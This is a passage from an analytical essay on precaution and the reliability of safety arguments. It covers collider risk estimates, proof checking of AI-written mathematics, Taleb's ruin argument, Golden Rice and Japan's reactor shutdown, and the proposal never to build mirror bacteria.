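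Small chances of error accumulate in a long argument. The strangelet analysis based on exploding stars takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, far above the risk it reported. Real error rates can be much higher. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results. Kent mistakenly doubled one of Brookhaven's figures in his paper on careless risk estimates. He corrected it in 2015, twelve years later, after Eric Johnson queried it.

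An independent check reduces the total because the danger goes unnoticed only if both arguments fail. In the example above, suppose a second argument also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the flaws add one in a billion to the risk instead of one in a million. But if both arguments rest on an assumption that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false, they will fail together at least that often. The flaws then add at least one in 10 million to the risk, however carefully each team works.

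The safety case for black holes has some of this protection. If black holes don't evaporate through Hawking radiation, the survival of the Earth and Sun still rules out danger from charged ones, and the survival of dense stars rules it out for neutral ones. The people involved were less independent than these arguments. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety came from CERN's theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings was due to take up a visiting post at CERN. Repeated reviews by people who share assumptions can miss even simple mistakes. In 2007, one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces, which four engineering reviews had also missed.

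### An error rate from 722 manuscripts

Ord and colleagues based their 1-in-1,000 figure partly on retractions in the life sciences. Journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggested a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

A newer figure comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

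3 ÷ 722 ≈ 0.42%, or about 1 in 240

Using this rate in the worked example instead of 1 in 1,000 raises the total from about one in a million to about four in a million.

That figure is only a rough guide. The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and one mistake in 722 manuscripts is a rate of 0.14%. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts at the same time, and counting those as well gives 2.4%, though some of the revisions were minor and one only updated a citation. Nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day, so some errors may not have been found. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicts that most of the manuscripts will prove correct or repairable but that some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

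The sample is also selective. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. About 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer could check. If the same share applies to the manuscripts, and the three withdrawn ones had no such proofs, the withdrawal rate among manuscripts without them is about 0.7%. Unlike pure mathematics, a collider safety argument also needs measurements and a model of the world.

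OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, says in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that the company should have released the machine-checked manuscripts first.

### What a proof checker removes

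The computer-checkable proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, so it would have rejected the sign error.

People find this kind of checking very hard. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99% sure of it. That leaves a 1-in-100 chance of a flaw, ten times the figure in the worked example. One of the proof's creators then led a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014.

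In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, might have a bug, as it has had before. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that there are versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that these versions are unlikely to share a bug. Every version that mathematicians tried accepted the proof.

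Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends asking four questions about any proof checked in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Software can largely answer the last three, but a person has to decide whether the statement is right. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's library already contained a one-line definition written by someone other than Alpöge.

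In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the logic is flawless but that mathematicians disagree about whether it answers the original question. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University similarly argues that OpenAI's work on the equations behind particle physics proved a weaker kind of existence than the official problem statement requires.

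A proof checker could have confirmed that Giddings and Mangano's growth times followed from their equations, but not that the ages of white dwarfs were right, and it could not have detected a missing consideration such as the survivorship problem. If theory, model and calculation each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, perfect checking of the calculation reduces the chance of a flaw from about 3 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

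### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid every action, even if no argument is completely certain. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so. Not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. By contrast, physicists had described a specific way strangelets could destroy the Earth, and nobody had described a way that leaving RHIC switched off could do so.

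Some physicists defended the LHC with a version of the pencil argument. CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* that quantum mechanics gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, though this never happens. Another physicist said the LHC might, with minuscule probability, make dragons. Johnson objects that the critics were worried about black holes, which the LHC might produce according to published theories. They had never relied on the general possibility that anything might happen.

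The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. The burden of proof therefore falls mainly on those who dismiss a danger, just as it falls on prosecutors because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price admits that someone could abuse this rule by inventing a big enough disaster. To guard against that, he would rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection hardly applies to his own subject, AI, because the probabilities that experts cite there are far from tiny.

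The probability that a collider will cause a catastrophe is tiny, so the decision to run one depends on expert judgement. Most physicists who understood strangelets and black holes were not worried, which counts strongly in favour of going ahead. But many of them also wanted the experiments to happen, so their confidence was not an independent check on safety.

Price's rule does not say how improbable a catastrophe has to be. People have suggested very different limits:

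| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents per airline flight, which Price offers as a crude upper limit | 1 in 10 million | 600 |
| The natural risk of extinction from an asteroid | About 1 in a billion per year | 6 per year |
| British rules on nuclear waste, which Kent scaled up from a few deaths to everyone | 1 in 1,000 trillion per year | 0.000006 per year |

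Some people at CERN and Brookhaven favoured the asteroid standard. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger does not excuse an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that many more die of natural causes. He thought that counting future generations might justify a limit 10 million times stricter than the one based on nuclear waste.

No single safety argument could show that a risk is as low as Kent wanted, because the chance of a flaw in the argument is too large. Taken literally, his limit might stop almost any experiment for which someone had described a plausible catastrophe. His practical proposals are much easier to adopt. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit in advance, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate well before the experiment began. For RHIC, he suggested more theoretical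 research and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments.

Delaying RHIC for a few months of outside review would have done little harm. CERN might have had a chance to make some discoveries first, but nobody's life depended on the results. As far as anyone can tell, RHIC turned out to need no further precautions. The review would still have been worthwhile, because it might have exposed the "comfortable margin" mistake before the government relied on it.

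### Courts and the word "zero"

Opponents of both colliders went to court, but no court stopped either machine. In 2008 two critics of the LHC sued in a federal court in Hawaii, which dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether the collider was safe. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010. It held that the complainant had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause the alleged harm, even if that harm threatened the whole Earth. This ruling is close to the reply about the pencil, and it leaves the initial burden of proof on the person who alleges the danger.

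Courts can halt activities that endanger life. In a 1946 case about coal mining beneath a railway, an American appeals court said it would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But Johnson finds that judges often treat risks as known probabilities and leave the numbers to experts. In 1997 a court used such figures when it refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying plutonium.

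CERN gave judges no figures to use. Engelen said its officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. The wording also became stronger as it moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", CERN's safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee above it said the group had provided proof. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on the safety report, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", though he agreed the public was entitled to them.

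Johnson proposes that judges look at how a safety argument was produced, since they cannot check the physics. They could ask whether its creators had careers at stake, how many judgement calls it required, and whether the same experts are as confident about risks outside their field. The physicist Lisa Randall, for instance, considered the danger from LHC black holes negligible but warned that financial experts had overlooked unlikely disasters and had conflicts of interest. The answers could give a judge good grounds to order an outside review before the machine starts. But they cannot show whether a collider is dangerous, and almost any specialised safety report would do badly on some of the questions.

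## Genetically modified crops and the cost of waiting

Delaying a collider would have made physicists wait, but children can go blind or die if a crop that prevents blindness is delayed, so anyone who asks for that delay needs a stronger reason.

Plant breeders make genetically modified crops by inserting or altering genes in a laboratory, using techniques developed from the recombinant DNA work of the 1970s. Most of these crops resist insects or weedkillers. Golden Rice, the most disputed of them, contains extra beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A.

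### Taleb's ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defended the principle but opposed invoking it against every risk. Nassim Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events. He and his co-authors would apply precaution only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. There, whoever proposes the action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Everywhere else, people should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

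"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" sorts risks by whether harm stays local and whether a single event can outweigh all the others. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person barely changes the total weight of a crowd. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion, and statisticians say that quantities like wealth have fat tails. Pandemics have fat tails and spread, so the principle applies to them. It does not apply to crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death does not cause others.

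On this account, the precautionary principle mostly doesn't apply to nuclear power. A reactor accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the danger at length and the damage stays regional. Taleb and colleagues would reconsider only if the world used nuclear power on a very large scale. They also exempt vaccines.

Taleb and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies to genetically modified crops. Pollen can carry inserted genes into wild plants, and nobody can then remove them. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over huge areas. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified, much of it grown for processed food. Taleb and colleagues also argue that traditional breeding limits mistakes, because a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads. Putting a fish gene into a tomato skips that long period of local testing.

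### The arithmetic of repeated risks

Suppose every exposure to a technology carries the same chance of ruin, *p*, and the exposures are independent. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* of them is:

survival = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, a single exposure looks safe. But the chance of survival falls to 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, after 10,000 exposures, and to about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable, because any reasoning that justifies the first exposure also justifies the next.

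That conclusion depends on *p* staying the same. If the risk changes from step to step, survival is the product of the separate chances:

survival = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If no single step is certain to end in ruin, this product stays above zero when the risks add up to a finite number and falls to zero when they do not. The table compares three cases in which the risk starts at 1 in 10,000.

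| Risk at each step | Chance of surviving 10,000 steps | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | 0 |
| Divided by the number of the step (half at the second, a third at the third) | 99.90% | 0 |
| Halved each time | 99.98% | 99.98% |

In the last row, the risks never add up to more than 1 in 5,000, however many steps people take. The risks in the middle row lead to ruin only in theory, because the number of steps needed to lower the chance of survival to 50% has about 3,000 digits.

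If each trial teaches people enough to make the next one much safer, they can go on experimenting indefinitely at a small total risk. Merely surviving teaches them too little. Someone who starts out thinking every level of risk per step equally likely should put the risk of the next step at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe ones, and those risks add up without limit. To bring the risk down faster, people need tests that reveal a problem while it is still small. Taleb and colleagues recommend much the same policy, tinkering behind barriers so that a local failure provides information and cannot become a global one.

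The estimate of total risk also depends on assuming that each planting's risk is independent. Often people are unsure whether a technology can cause ruin at all, as they once were about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that modified crops are ruinous and otherwise they are harmless. Then 10,000 plantings carry a total risk of at most 1 in 10,000, compared with 63% if each planting independently carries a 1-in-10,000 risk.

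Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on taking the risk repeatedly. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent, so any non-zero chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. The philosopher Henk van den Belt has compared strong precaution to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to worship God however unlikely God's existence is. But a jealous Odin might also exist and punish that worship forever, so the same reasoning also rules out worshipping God. Likewise, someone could imagine a chain of events in which refusing a genetically modified crop leads to famine, war and extinction. Both options would then be infinitely bad, and the only way to choose would be to compare how probable the two disasters are.

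### Do modified crops belong with existential risks?

The evidence on ordinary harm is reassuring. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe than foods from conventional crops. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where they had eaten far less, and found no differences it could attribute to the crops. Genes had spread from modified crops to wild relatives, but the committee knew of no case in which this had damaged the environment. It also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers.

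More recent assessments also report no evidence of harm from genetically modified crops. At a workshop described in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), a former dean of public health at the University of the Philippines said that data from 2016 to 2025 confirmed no adverse health effects. ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology, so it could be expected to choose speakers who support it. In The Tribune's *Nobel laureate urges India to reconsider stance on genetically modified crops*, the biologist Richard Roberts says that nobody has demonstrated a safety problem in 35 years.

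Taleb and colleagues reply that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. This is correct as a point about statistics. Regulators in the Philippines have approved 225 genetic modifications for food, feed, processing or planting. Even if all 225 had been in wide use for years without a disaster, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1.3% for each one, so such a track record cannot show that the chance of ruin is one in a million.

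The stronger objection is that nobody has described how an ordinary modified crop would cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues show that a gene can spread and may be impossible to recall, but something can spread widely without threatening civilisation. Rice plants already make beta-carotene in their leaves, and Golden Rice has two added genes that restart the process in the grain. If those genes reached wild rice, some wild plants might have yellow grains. Farmers could also stop sowing Golden Rice.

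Planting one variety everywhere is dangerous because a single disease can destroy the whole harvest. Taleb and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century potato famine as an example, but those potatoes came from traditional breeding. The remedy is to grow more varieties, whether or not some of them are genetically modified.

The argument would be much more convincing if it were limited to particular modifications. An engineered trait that helped a plant outcompete its wild relatives, or made a staple food poisonous to people who ate it for years, could do widespread damage before anyone noticed. Regulators therefore have good reason to examine each trait separately. Treating every modified crop as an extinction risk ignores information they could easily get.

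### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency weakens children's immune systems and can destroy their corneas. The World Health Organization has long estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 deficient children go blind each year and that half of them die within 12 months. Many children with the deficiency eat little except rice.

*Golden Rice, VAD, Covid and Public Health*, by Dubock, Wesseler and colleagues, dates the start of research on Golden Rice to 1991 and the proof of concept to 1999. Early versions contained as little as 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would need to eat about 3 kg of rice a day, a figure that assumed the child got vitamin A from nothing else. Developers later reached 35 micrograms per gram. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which helped develop the crop, says it can supply up to 30 to 50% of the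 average vitamin A requirement of young children and pregnant women.

Greenpeace and other groups opposed the crop in many countries, and activists attacked at least one test field. Regulators required much more evidence than for conventional varieties. Breeding problems also caused delay, as some lines tested in the early 2010s yielded less than ordinary rice. Researchers hurt the project further by testing the rice on Chinese children without adequate consent, which Taleb and colleagues cite as a reason for distrust.

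Taleb and colleagues call the argument that modified crops are needed to prevent famine deceitful, and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They point out that Golden Rice has alternatives, such as adding vitamins to food. This is a fair point about its benefits, which should be measured against those alternatives. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, answer that the alternatives had been available for years without solving the problem. They also cite estimates that Golden Rice would cost $3.10 to $19.40 for each healthy year of life it saved in India, much less than the alternatives.

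### Counting what the delay cost

Wesseler and Zilberman, both agricultural economists, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years to a ten-year delay of Golden Rice, counting both years lost to early death and years lived with blindness or illness. They started from an estimate that India lost 2.3 million life-years annually to vitamin A deficiency, including those lost to about 71,600 child deaths. In their pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would have saved about 204,000 of these each year, or 9%. That comes to just over 2 million over ten years, which fell to 1.4 million after they discounted future benefits by 3% a year.

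The estimate looks cautious in its pessimistic scenario but not in its starting date. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that farmers could have had the rice in 2002, three years after the first prototype. Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* dates the current variety to 2005 and assumes that countries could have introduced it between 2006 and 2013. If India could have started only in 2006, the loss by 2012 would be about 1.2 million years before discounting, compared with 2 million for a 2002 start. Wesseler and Zilberman nonetheless maintained in *Golden Rice* (2016), a reply to critics, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy years.

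Olvera estimated in 2026 that delaying Golden Rice killed about 106,000 children in 11 countries. The estimate assumes that Golden Rice would eventually have made up 70% of the rice grown there. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) blames Greenpeace and its allies for all of these deaths, which ignores the breeding problems and governments' choices.

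The total may also be too high. By Olvera's national figures, golden rice would prevent about 14,000 deaths a year if it replaced all domestic rice. But the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates causes of death worldwide, put all deaths from vitamin A deficiency at around 17,000 in 2021. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Olvera counts deaths that the study attributes to other causes. *Allow Golden Rice to save lives*, by Wu, Wesseler and colleagues, puts deaths at about 2 million a year in the early 1990s. Deaths have fallen steeply since then, so each further year of delay causes fewer of them than it once did. But even if the true total is a tenth of Olvera's, the delay killed more than 10,000 children.

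Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated when a government might reasonably wait. They valued an immediate launch in India at $2.76 billion, minus whatever hidden harm the government feared. They valued waiting at $1.07 billion, assuming a 50% chance that the fears would prove groundless and an average wait of ten years to find out. Waiting was therefore the better choice only if the feared harm exceeded about $1.7 billion. They inferred that India's government had acted as if the harm were at least that large, and took the figure as a measure of the opposition's power. This inference is weak, because governments also delay out of inertia. But the calculation does show why the dispute over ruin is so important, since an infinite feared harm would always make waiting the better choice, regardless of how many children go blind in the meantime.

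### The Philippine ruling and the position in 2026

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial planting. Fourteen opponents, including Greenpeace, then asked for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. The judges reasoned that "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" gave rise to potentially grave threats to people and the environment, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The court banned commercial planting until the government agencies submitted proof of safety.

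The judges narrowed their order that August to protect the right to due process, but they kept the ban because of a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's impact. Under the Rio declaration, a lack of such certainty is no excuse for inaction, whereas the ruling required certainty before anyone could plant the crop. No new food could meet that standard, and most existing foods couldn't either. Food safety regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already assessed the rice favourably.

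The Philippine Rice Research Institute, the government body that developed the crop locally, appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the ban was still in force in December 2025 while the court considered the case. Filipino farmers were meanwhile growing modified corn on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc to reduce anaemia and stunted growth. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that MASIPAG, a farmers' network that had also fought Golden Rice, wanted planting suspended. The network argued that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that farmers could end up in debt to seed companies. These are serious concerns about farming policy, but neither is a threat of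 ruin.

Judges also need scientific advice from people with nothing to gain. In autumn 2026 ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, an industry group, ran a two-day event for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, with a visit to a seed plant. An earlier workshop, which ISAAA organised with the seed company Bayer, had called for a "calibrated, risk-based" use of the precautionary principle. That advice is sensible, but it would be more credible coming from a neutral scientific body.

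India, where most of the potential benefit is, has still not made Golden Rice available. Olvera estimates that a full switch to the crop would prevent about 10,400 deaths a year in India and about 130 in the Philippines. The Philippine ban therefore probably causes few deaths directly, though it may discourage other governments from approving the crop.

### The deaths after Japan closed its reactors

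In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Within 14 months all of Japan's reactors had stopped. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019).

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used the rises in electricity prices as a natural experiment. Because the shutdown had caused the rises, they could separate the effect of prices from that of the weather. They estimated how much less electricity people used as prices rose, then how much deadlier cold weather became when people used less. They concluded that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities,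 which have 28% of its population. If the rate was the same in the rest of the country, the national total was about 4,600.

By comparison, Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and cite projections that radiation will eventually kill 130 people. On these figures, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to save as many people as it killed.

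The national figure is uncertain because people in small towns may heat their homes differently. The study also leaves out deaths from burning more fossil fuel, which would make the shutdown look worse, and the land and homes that another accident might contaminate, which would make it look better. The abstract of the revised version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports extra deaths in very cold weather but no longer says that these outnumber deaths from the accident. Most deaths from the accident also resulted from a precaution, since the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation is likely to. Some evacuation was clearly necessary, but hurriedly moving frail hospital patients can be more dangerous than a small dose of radiation.

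### Sunstein's objection

A strong precautionary principle forbids any option that threatens serious harm. Sunstein objects that it therefore forbids both action and inaction, and his objection applies to both Golden Rice and nuclear power. Planting Golden Rice might harm an ecosystem, but banning it leaves some children blind. Similarly, running a reactor risks a meltdown, but closing it leaves some old people in cold homes.

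Sunstein thinks people overlook the harm precaution can cause because they notice some dangers more readily than others. A nuclear meltdown is vivid and has an obvious cause. Deaths caused by high electricity prices aren't identified on death certificates, so economists had to find them in statistics. People also tend to assume that nature is benign, which makes a modified plant seem more threatening than a natural deficiency.

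One reply is to keep precautions proportionate, largely by applying Steel's consistency test, which requires that the precautionary principle not condemn the precaution it recommends. If the trigger is "serious harm to many children", a ban on Golden Rice fails the test. A smaller measure might pass, such as planting the rice in a few provinces, checking nearby wild rice for the new genes and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. Japan could have restarted reactors one at a time as each passed inspection, or helped poorer households pay for heating while the reactors were closed. Subsidies would have reduced the harm even if the dispute over nuclear safety remained unsettled.

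Proportionality requires at least a rough estimate of the harm from going ahead and from waiting, and the precautionary principle is supposed to help when people lack such an estimate. But researchers could estimate the harm from waiting quite well for Golden Rice and the reactors, and governments could have asked for those estimates before deciding.

Taleb and colleagues reply instead that the principle should be reserved for global ruin, which they say Sunstein fails to distinguish from local harm. When only one option could end civilisation, the choice is no longer symmetrical. Thousands of deaths from a delay are terrible, but unlike extinction, they leave survivors who can change the policy. Sunstein accepts part of this, and has proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under Taleb's rule, precaution would not have justified closing Japan's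 reactors either, because the danger was regional and well studied.

This reply is the better one for existential risks, but it depends heavily on correct classification. If regulators wrongly put a harmless crop in the ruin category, no number of deaths from delay would justify approving it. They should therefore demand a specific and plausible route to ruin before they apply the rule, such as the one critics of colliders could provide for strangelets. Regulators also can't use this reply to choose between two options that both carry some chance of ruin. People on both sides of the debate about delaying advanced AI believe that this is true of both delaying and proceeding.

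### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism (the movement to improve human beings through technology), proposed a rival rule called the proactionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to justify the restriction, account for the opportunities lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. He also wants people to judge risks by the available science rather than by public fears, and to treat natural and technological risks alike. The sociologist Steve Fuller has predicted that the choice between precaution and proaction will replace the left-right divide in politics.

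More's rule gives the better answer on Golden Rice. Under it, opponents would have had to show a danger large enough to justify leaving children without the crop, and they had no such evidence. If a problem had appeared later, farmers could have gone back to ordinary seed.

The rule works badly when the first clear evidence of harm might be the catastrophe itself. Critics of a self-spreading organism, for example, might be unable to prove that it is dangerous before it is released. More's demand that restrictions match the size of the harm gives some protection, since extinction is the largest possible harm. But critics still have to produce the evidence, and the developer usually has the laboratory, the data and the money.

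## The proposal never to build mirror bacteria

Thirty-eight scientists argued in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. No such organism existed, and no laboratory could yet make one. Some of the scientists had been working towards making one. They wanted to stop early because the first clear evidence of danger might come only after such an organism had escaped.

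### Molecular handedness

Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. Living things use almost entirely one form of each main type of molecule. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A cell's parts work by fitting together, so a reversed molecule often doesn't fit.

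In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because evolution works in small steps and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once. Mirror bacteria could therefore come only from a laboratory.

Chemists already make mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA. The body breaks these molecules down slowly and its immune system tends to ignore them, so they could be used as long-lasting drugs. The molecules cannot reproduce, which limits the harm from any accident. Most of the dispute over the proposal is about how much of this related chemistry can safely continue.

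### Why immune systems and predators might fail

The properties that make mirror molecules good drugs could be disastrous in an organism that multiplies. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) explains that ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and that a healthy immune system clears them. But immune systems recognise invaders largely by their molecular shape, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. If the immune system also missed mirror bacteria, they could multiply unchecked and perhaps kill their host. Animals and plants might be as vulnerable as people.

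Outside the body, viruses and other predators limit the number of bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 authors, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was completely sure the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria might then spread like an invasive species and keep reinfecting people, crops and wildlife.

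Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", though they did not predict them. That is still a much more specific route to ruin than anyone has described for an ordinary modified crop.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 relied on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Adamala and colleagues considered similar safeguards and rejected them. Evolution or human error might defeat a safeguard, and once a safe version existed, someone else could remove its protections fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

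### The scientists who changed their minds

Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), a feature in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a four-day meeting in Virginia in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists discussed which daring ideas the US National Science Foundation should fund. Mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. That year the foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

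Kate Adamala and John Glass had begun working on a mirror cell at around the same time. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they call themselves passionate defenders of scientific freedom who seldom support bans, but they make an exception for mirror bacteria. Most of the 38 authors at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. Like Parnas when he resigned from the missile defence panel, those who had worked towards mirror cells were arguing against their own professional interests, which makes their warning more credible.

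They recommended that:

- nobody should permit or fund research that aims to create mirror bacteria, unless compelling evidence shows that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous;
- governments and scientists should prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins;
- authorities should consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks, and passing further laws;
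- chemists should remain free to make mirror molecules for other purposes, and most research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

They also suggested studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and how to detect mirror bacteria, without building one or its key precursors.

The authors thought the capability was at least a decade away. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, estimated 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars. These forecasts are rough, and faster progress in AI could shorten the timeline. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published in October 2026, warns that AI and synthetic biology are bringing mirror life closer.

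### Stopping before the capability exists

A halt causes the smallest losses when nobody has a product to give up. The main practical reason to build a mirror bacterium would be to manufacture mirror molecules, and Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make those in other ways. The proposal therefore comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up.

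The usual alternative is to watch a technology develop and tighten the rules as problems appear. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, argues that this would not work here because there are few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible.

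The drawback of stopping so early is the thin evidence. Experts at a British government meeting thought that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life were created. If so, supporters of the research may never produce the "compelling evidence" that would lift the ban. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a similar problem at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In 2015 the organisers of a summit on human gene editing had advised waiting for a "societal consensus" without defining one. Charo said that a moratorium without criteria for lifting it is in effect a prohibition.

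Her complaint applies to the *Science* article, which does not specify what evidence would be enough. Naming results that laboratories can get safely, such as a strong immune response to a wide range of mirror molecules, would partly answer it. Even if nobody ever met the standard, the loss would be small unless the ban covered the chemistry as well as the organism, in which case it would be much larger.

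### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues proposed two limits on research, one based on its purpose and the other on what a laboratory makes. Funders can easily adopt a rule based on purpose, and it restricts almost no chemistry. But a better method for making mirror proteins is as useful to someone trying to make a mirror cell as it is to a drug company, so the chemist's intentions give no protection once the method is public.

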